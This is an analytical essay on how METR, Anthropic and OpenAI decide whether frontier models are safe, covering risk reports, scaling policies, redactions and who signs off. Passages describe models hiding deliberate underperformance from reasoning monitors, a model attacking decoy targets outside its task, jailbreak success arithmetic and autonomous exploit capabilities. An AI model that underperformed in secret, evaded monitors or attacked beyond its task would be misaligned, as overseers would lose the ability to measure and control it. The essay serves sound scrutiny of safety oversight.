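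That reasoning is uncomfortable, because it makes a model that behaves well more worrying than one that misbehaves. It makes sense only if somebody can measure how much misbehaviour the developer's monitoring misses. METR accepted that ordinary testing before release can't establish this and that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems. Later in the year, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR's October summary, they found several new vulnerabilities, which is a reason to give the June reassurance less weight.

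### What METR took on trust

For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR began sending OpenAI a list of questions that its tests couldn't answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the list an "assurance checklist" and says the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. METR left some of the checklist's details and wording out of the public report. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato said the other redactions were some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

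In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that November, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances beside the assumptions they supported:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told it |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information or mislead testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
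| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
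| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| The 20-hour upper bound was reasonable | OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind it |

METR stated that it had assumed these answers were true and had not independently verified them. It could partly check for deliberate underperformance by examining 81 records of the model's reasoning, some by hand and the rest with a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier tests. It found no deliberate underperformance in those records. It had no comparable way to check whether OpenAI knew of contrary evidence.

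Publishing the list is useful even though the answers are unverified. A reader can see which parts of the conclusion would fail if OpenAI was wrong, and the company has made specific statements that someone could later show to be false. But the public version is METR's summary, so it would be harder to hold OpenAI to its exact words.

The November report also includes a dated account of METR's access. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary draft of its report on 14 November. "Two weeks of access" would have been accurate, but readers would not have known how little of that time came after the bug notice.

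METR didn't report how many days it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did list what OpenAI supplied, including the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. For Claude Opus 5.5 that September, METR reported ten business days of access. It used five tasks and asked directly whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It also said it wasn't verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

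### Who could change the text

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review would only protect confidential information and intellectual property. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. But it warned that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

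When a company has the right to block publication of an evaluation, the main danger is that worrying reports, or the worrying parts of mixed ones, never appear. A reader who sees ten reassuring evaluations and no alarming ones therefore can't conclude that evaluators found nothing alarming. The right to block doesn't make a wholly reassuring report much less credible, because the company would have had no reason to block it. An evaluator that hopes to get access to the next model may also soften its wording without being asked.

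For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Editing gives Anthropic more direct influence than checking for confidential details would, but METR's sign-off makes METR answerable for any changes Anthropic made. Publishing the first draft as well would let readers see the edits.

METR has tried to limit its financial dependence on AI developers. It relies on donations, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no payment for this work. Developers do give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. However much money it raises, it needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

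The reports on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 all list "METR" as the author. The November 2026 update on capabilities names 11 contributors, but this shows who did the work, not who approved the conclusions. METR therefore takes responsibility for its evaluations as an organisation, as it does for its separate reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It gives the GPT-5.6 Sol report no formal assurance level, and readers can't tell who at METR decided that the evidence was good enough.

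## Anthropic's named officer and its risk reports

Anthropic has been clearer than METR about who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the latter post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

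### How a Capability Report led to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied from May 2025 until February 2026. It put the burden of proof on the company, which had to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold before releasing it with ordinary safeguards. The decision took five steps:

1. Staff checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of progress in elicitation. The officer could also order full testing at his discretion.
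2. In full testing, staff mapped the most likely threats and looked for strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to try to elicit those skills with a realistic attacker's resources, from versions without safety training. They also forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.
3. Staff wrote a Capability Report, which made the affirmative case that the threshold was far enough away and recommended what to do about release.
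4. The chief executive and the officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether that case succeeded.
5. If they decided to release the model, they sent their decision, the report and any feedback to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy.

If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It would then strengthen its safeguards and describe them in a Safeguards Report, which went to the same two people.

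The Board and the Trust received the decision but didn't have to approve it. Anthropic could ask outside experts for comments, but it generally did so to improve its future methods. For "high-stakes issues" only, the two executives would "likely" seek comments before deciding.

On one reading, the executives could reject a reassuring report but not overturn a worrying one, because the steps cover only the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. That would usefully limit their power. But the people who wrote the report worked for the chief executive, and the policy didn't specify who decided that the case had failed.

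Staff could express disagreement in several ways. Internal teams commented on each report, and their comments went to the Board and the Trust. Anyone could anonymously tell the officer about a possible breach of the policy, and complaints about the officer could go to a Board member. Anthropic promised to protect people from retaliation and to provide a separate way to raise concerns about a model's overall risk. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

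The officer also decided what ambiguous wording in the policy meant, so an employee who reported a breach might be asking him to reconsider his own interpretation. Anthropic has since improved this by letting staff go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and by giving the Board quarterly updates on complaints, whether substantiated or not. Anthropic still doesn't have to tell the public when its staff dispute a conclusion, although STREAM's criterion on disagreement calls for this disclosure.

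### The 2024 self-review

After a year under the first version of the policy, Anthropic checked whether it had followed its own rules. Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortfalls in its public log of changes:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
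- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as getting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy called for.

The missing techniques could have changed a conclusion, though three days could hardly have done so. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but it gave no figures for how much the techniques would have raised the scores, so outsiders couldn't check this.

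Anthropic then began tracking gaps in elicitation systematically, which was a real improvement. It also extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed requirement for the scaling margin. It said that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the company had set the rules, judged its own compliance, decided that its breaches posed minimal risk and then relaxed two of the rules it had broken. It deserves credit for disclosing these problems, because outsiders would have struggled to find them.

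### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model for which Anthropic couldn't justify using only ordinary safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic assumed these people had funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023.

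The result of the planning trial described earlier was too close to Anthropic's limit to rule out the risk that the model could help novices, so the policy required stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic also had to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold, substantial help to experts in a state weapons programme, and it claimed to have ruled this out.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with these safeguards. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded theft by any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable,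 but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had a harder decision to make about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold, which was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Version 2.2 had let Anthropic rule this out easily by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic probably could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4.6, since METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

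Anthropic determined that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling that out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff.

Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had decided that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to make a similar argument about misaligned models, so it had already done much of that work. Readers could examine the risk itself, although the conclusion about the threshold still depended on judgement.

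A staff survey has some value here because people who work with a model every day know where it fails. To weigh it, readers need to know how many people answered, how the company chose them, what it asked and what they said. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. If they are a random sample, the formula used earlier for failed runs gives an upper limit of about 14% on the share of researchers who would say yes.

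That interval covers only the spread of opinion among staff, and the whole staff could be wrong. They use the same model on similar work, so they may all overlook the same ability. They may also know that a yes would delay a release. Follow-up questions can also bias the result. If the company asks only the people who said yes whether they had understood the question, the follow-up can lower the number of yeses but not raise it.

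METR collected opinions of this kind at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used interviews and informal polls on Slack. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

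Both figures could be right. A researcher may write code 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Or the staff may have overestimated the speedup, which is easy to do when imagining the same work without the tool. Either way, their answers are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic's current threshold is about.

### What version 3 changed

Two weeks after announcing its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company only to the first.

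Anthropic announced the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and blamed it on a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone.

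Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some internal ones, and describes their capabilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company has revised the policy at least four times since February. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

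| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the case is adequate? | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive and officer |
| When do the Board and the Trust see the decision? | Before Anthropic goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
| When must they approve it? | Never | When the case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose |
| When must outsiders review the reasoning? | Never, though Anthropic would seek expert input | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Trust asks |
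| Who approves the reviewers? | Not specified | The Trust, after Anthropic consults the Board |
| Who approves changes to the policy? | The Board, consulting the Trust | The Board, consulting the Trust |

The Trust gained real powers, but Anthropic no longer has to show the Board or the Trust an ordinary decision before acting on it. Anthropic needs their approval for a report only if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If Anthropic considers its own risk low, it can go ahead without that argument, and so without their approval.

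A less obvious change concerns unclear evidence. Version 2.2 treated a threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show otherwise, so uncertainty was a reason for stronger safeguards, as it was for Opus 4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the AI-research threshold crossed if it *determines* that this has happened, which leaves Anthropic to decide what to do about uncertainty.

Neither version requires a published report to be signed or to name the people who approved it. Readers who know who held the two posts at the time can work out who was responsible, but only if Anthropic announces each change of officer. METR's readers can't do this. The officer also approves "relevant" decisions to deploy a model, but the system card published with each model doesn't have to go through the steps for drafting, reviewing and approving a Risk Report.

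### Confidence in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses much of its confidence in words. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely".

Anthropic supports that second claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, the training of the models in question and its tests of their alignment. It concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

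Whether that works depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each argument divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three. Four independent arguments would bring the probability down to about 1%. If all four relied on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it by now, they might be worth little more than one argument, leaving the probability near 25%. A reader can't tell these cases apart from a grade given in words. Anthropic does list limitations that could affect several of the arguments together, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

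Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. Claude may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not an independent judge of whether Claude models are hiding something.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and a threshold for the whole company

Anthropic's threshold for AI research once depended mainly on replacing a junior researcher, but this had changed by the time it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, progress must reach twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase.

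Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold a year, measured in effective compute, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That figure is below the threshold, but it is a lower bound, so the estimate couldn't rule out a doubling. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to explain why the threshold was still far enough away. It didn't declare the threshold crossed in September.

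A verdict on one released model also can't establish the pace of the whole company. METR's estimate of 1.9 times includes unreleased models, and thezvi notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7. The newer estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives a chance of around 40% that the true rate had at least doubled.

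METR published that estimate on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's concerns a single model and the filing's concerns the company's direction.

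The difference could affect whether a report gets outside review. Review is compulsory only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it but none of its current models has, a literal reader could conclude that no review is required. The Trust could still ask for one, and very likely would.

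### Where METR disagreed

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

That disagreement would have been serious under version 2.2, which required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out. Under version 3, both organisations could accept that the risk was low and differ only on whether the warning should already have been triggered. In November, METR employee Ajeya Cotra went further. Thezvi quotes her as writing that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

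Anthropic had changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. The revised wording excludes cases where AI tools make research much faster but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in the excluded cases the existing trend might simply continue. The reason is sound, and the change made little difference because progress did accelerate. But the chief executive and the officer both propose policy changes and decide whether a threshold has been crossed, so outsiders should look closely at a revision made shortly before an assessment.

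METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more access than METR had for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 11 weeks, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and internal data, and interviewed staff. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

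McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. The safety argument is good, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge how much of the secrecy it justifies. Version 3.4 requires an outside reviewer to give an opinion on that question in any formal review.

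### An officer who works for the company

The main objection to this arrangement is that both people who make the final decision work for the company they are judging. The chief executive has an obvious reason to want models released, especially before a share sale. The officer, Kaplan, is no more independent, because he was also Anthropic's chief science officer and, as a co-founder, almost certainly has a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having any financial interest in it but has no such rule for the officer.

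There is a good case for having an insider in the role. An insider can see the training data, talk to the people who ran the tests and stop a release that afternoon, while METR took 11 weeks to investigate. Anthropic's answer to the conflict of interest is to surround the two executives with people who can object:

- **Staff:** At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report. This would make it hard to hide a serious omission, although they also work for Anthropic and many may own shares. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the unredacted version.
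- **The Trust:** It can order an outside review of any Risk Report but can't block an ordinary one.
- **Outside reviewers:** They get the report within a week of the Board and the Trust, which means after the executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future.
- **Compliance auditors:** About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It doesn't check whether the conclusions were right.

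All of these checks can expose a bad decision, but only the Board and Trust approval, needed in special cases, has to happen before the decision takes effect. METR's disagreement about the July models became public nearly four months after the date it concerned. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models. The review came too late to affect the decision it examined, though it could influence the next one.

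thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time and has made few binding commitments. The company's record gives some support for that trust. It put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary, published its own breaches and let METR criticise its report. It also told investors that it had crossed a threshold it could have kept calling uncertain. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports.

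But the policy probably didn't require that pause. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. Otherwise Anthropic can decide for itself whether to pause and whether to resume.

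The policy also sets no penalty for an officer who approves a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. He answers to the chief executive and the Board, and the public can criticise him if it knows who he is. By contrast, US law requires a company's chief executive, finance chief and a majority of its directors to sign a filing like the November prospectus, and investors who lose money on the shares can sue them if it is materially misleading. The Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't have to sign it unless he also holds one of those positions. The law gives no similar right to sue to someone harmed because a Risk Report was wrong.

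## OpenAI's advisory group and its precautionary classifications

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release, though he can delegate the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises him. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the procedure. Since then, OpenAI has several times strengthened a model's safeguards without concluding that the model was dangerous. Its wording usually doesn't make clear how likely the danger was.

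### What OpenAI tracks

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas closely and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
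|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
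| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a separate list for further research, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. A model report can therefore follow the framework completely and have no threshold for any of these.

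OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model classified as High in biology or cybersecurity. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do harm inside the company or if stolen. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. It committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

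### Who recommends and who decides

Staff begin with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can determine whether the model has reached either level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or a laboratory study. It uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, so the scores alone don't decide the outcome.

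If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes.

Altman or his designate can reject any of these recommendations. He or his designate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary. The power to reverse decisions is stronger than any power Anthropic's Trust has over an ordinary release, but neither the committee nor the board has to approve a release beforehand.

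The framework identifies people by role but doesn't name them. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The company promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model, but not the group's recommendation or any dissent. Altman could therefore overrule the group without anyone outside the company learning of it.

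Named people do explain decisions to the press. When OpenAI held back some work in August 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. She said staff would be unable to proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes". Outsiders therefore know whom to question, but a person who explains a decision hasn't necessarily approved it.

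The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement requirement is a real check, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions. AI safety experts disagreed about the revised framework, according to Fortune (2025).

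### Treating a model as High

OpenAI's wording has ranged from an admission of ignorance to a plain finding:

| Date | Model and area | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
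| 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | "May meet" the Critical threshold |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | "We now believe" it meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, biology | "Precautionarily treated as High" |

ChatGPT agent could do research and use a web browser on a person's behalf. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that it appeared riskier than earlier models on some safety tests, and AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, an outside organization, tested its biological abilities. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, but the company lacked good evidence about them. Results from the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier didn't come out until the following February.

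OpenAI switched on the safeguards anyway, much as Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4 two months before. They included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for experts to review (Fortune, 2025). Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had acted without definitive evidence. A colleague said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protection.

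OpenAI used the same formula for GPT-5, and it was still treating its models as High in biology as a precaution 14 months after ChatGPT agent. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four biological tests, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Yet it wrote in the chapter's opening summary that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level, so anyone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had found the capability.

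The precautionary classification in cybersecurity didn't last as long. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its system card. OpenAI applied the safeguards without having established that the model could automate attacks in either of the ways the threshold describes. Those safeguards have since expanded to several layers. The model refuses harmful requests, automatic classifiers catch some that it doesn't refuse, and investigators look for misuse afterwards.

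By August, OpenAI was describing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High, with no mention of precaution. In that announcement, it didn't explain the firmer wording. One likely reason that cybersecurity moved faster than biology is that testers can watch a model break into a computer, but they have to recruit novices to learn whether a model helps them make a pathogen.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

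OpenAI announced its "cannot rule out" judgement on Astra the morning after reaching it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, bases the judgement on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but gives no scores. OpenAI was already restricting the model's network access, encrypting its weights and monitoring its reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules.

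Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI hadn't classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had handled the same doubt differently in February, when it put GPT-5.3-Codex in the higher class while the question was still open. In August it added safeguards and left Astra's class undecided. The stakes differed because a Critical classification could have obliged OpenAI to halt development.

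On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said preliminary evidence suggested that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Two weeks later it published the finding in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with much more evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
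- In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, since a single real success is enough to show that, as with the first complete attack on AISI's simulated network. But the threshold refers to finding and exploiting flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected critical systems without human intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI described one browser, one operating system and the V8 test, but didn't say how often Astra failed or how much the experts guided it. Generalising from those examples to "many" systems was a judgement, and probably a sound one, since browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets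 in ordinary use.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made eight independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the classifiers and account checks behind them.

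In another test, OpenAI planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI didn't give the number of tests in the text of the announcement, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

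The framework's rule about halting development is harder to check. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It then declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, but no new version appears to have come out before or since the Critical finding. Outsiders can therefore read about many of the safeguards OpenAI chose but can't compare them with a published standard for Critical models.

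They also depend on OpenAI for the classification itself. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute, credited the company with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that "Critical" is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI itself assesses whether it has been met.

### The thresholds Astra didn't reach

The system card also concludes that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. These conclusions are harder to support than the cybersecurity finding, because a model can hide an ability it has, whereas a working attack shows that the ability exists.

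OpenAI tested how well Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When told to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. The first layer of the company's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

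Astra was following instructions in these tests, and the result doesn't show that it underperformed in the biological ones. But Astra didn't exceed the threshold on any of the four current tests for Critical biology, and that is less reassuring when a model could have hidden its ability. The framework offers two remedies for underperformance: an elicitation method that overcomes it, or a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do. On some tests OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a high estimate for a model that refuses but doesn't help with one that gives wrong answers on purpose.

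### For and against precaution

A precautionary classification puts the burden of proof on the people who want fewer safeguards. The argument for this comes down to costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *L* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the harm a model could do is 20 times the cost of safeguards, the safeguards are worth having at any probability of harm above 5%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave a dangerous model unprotected in most of the cases where protection was worthwhile. Testers also tend to miss abilities that users later find. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi's commentary on the 2023 version, argues that a developer has to assume others can get more out of a model than it can demonstrate itself, and set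 its thresholds accordingly. OpenAI accepts this in the current version, which calls any single round of elicitation a lower bound on what a model can do.

A precautionary classification gives readers little information about how strong the evidence is. If OpenAI takes precautions when the probability that a model has a dangerous capability is above 5%, and announces a finding only when it is above 95%, then "precautionary" covers everything in between. A government deciding whether to prepare for an attack would want to know whether the company meant 10% or 90%.

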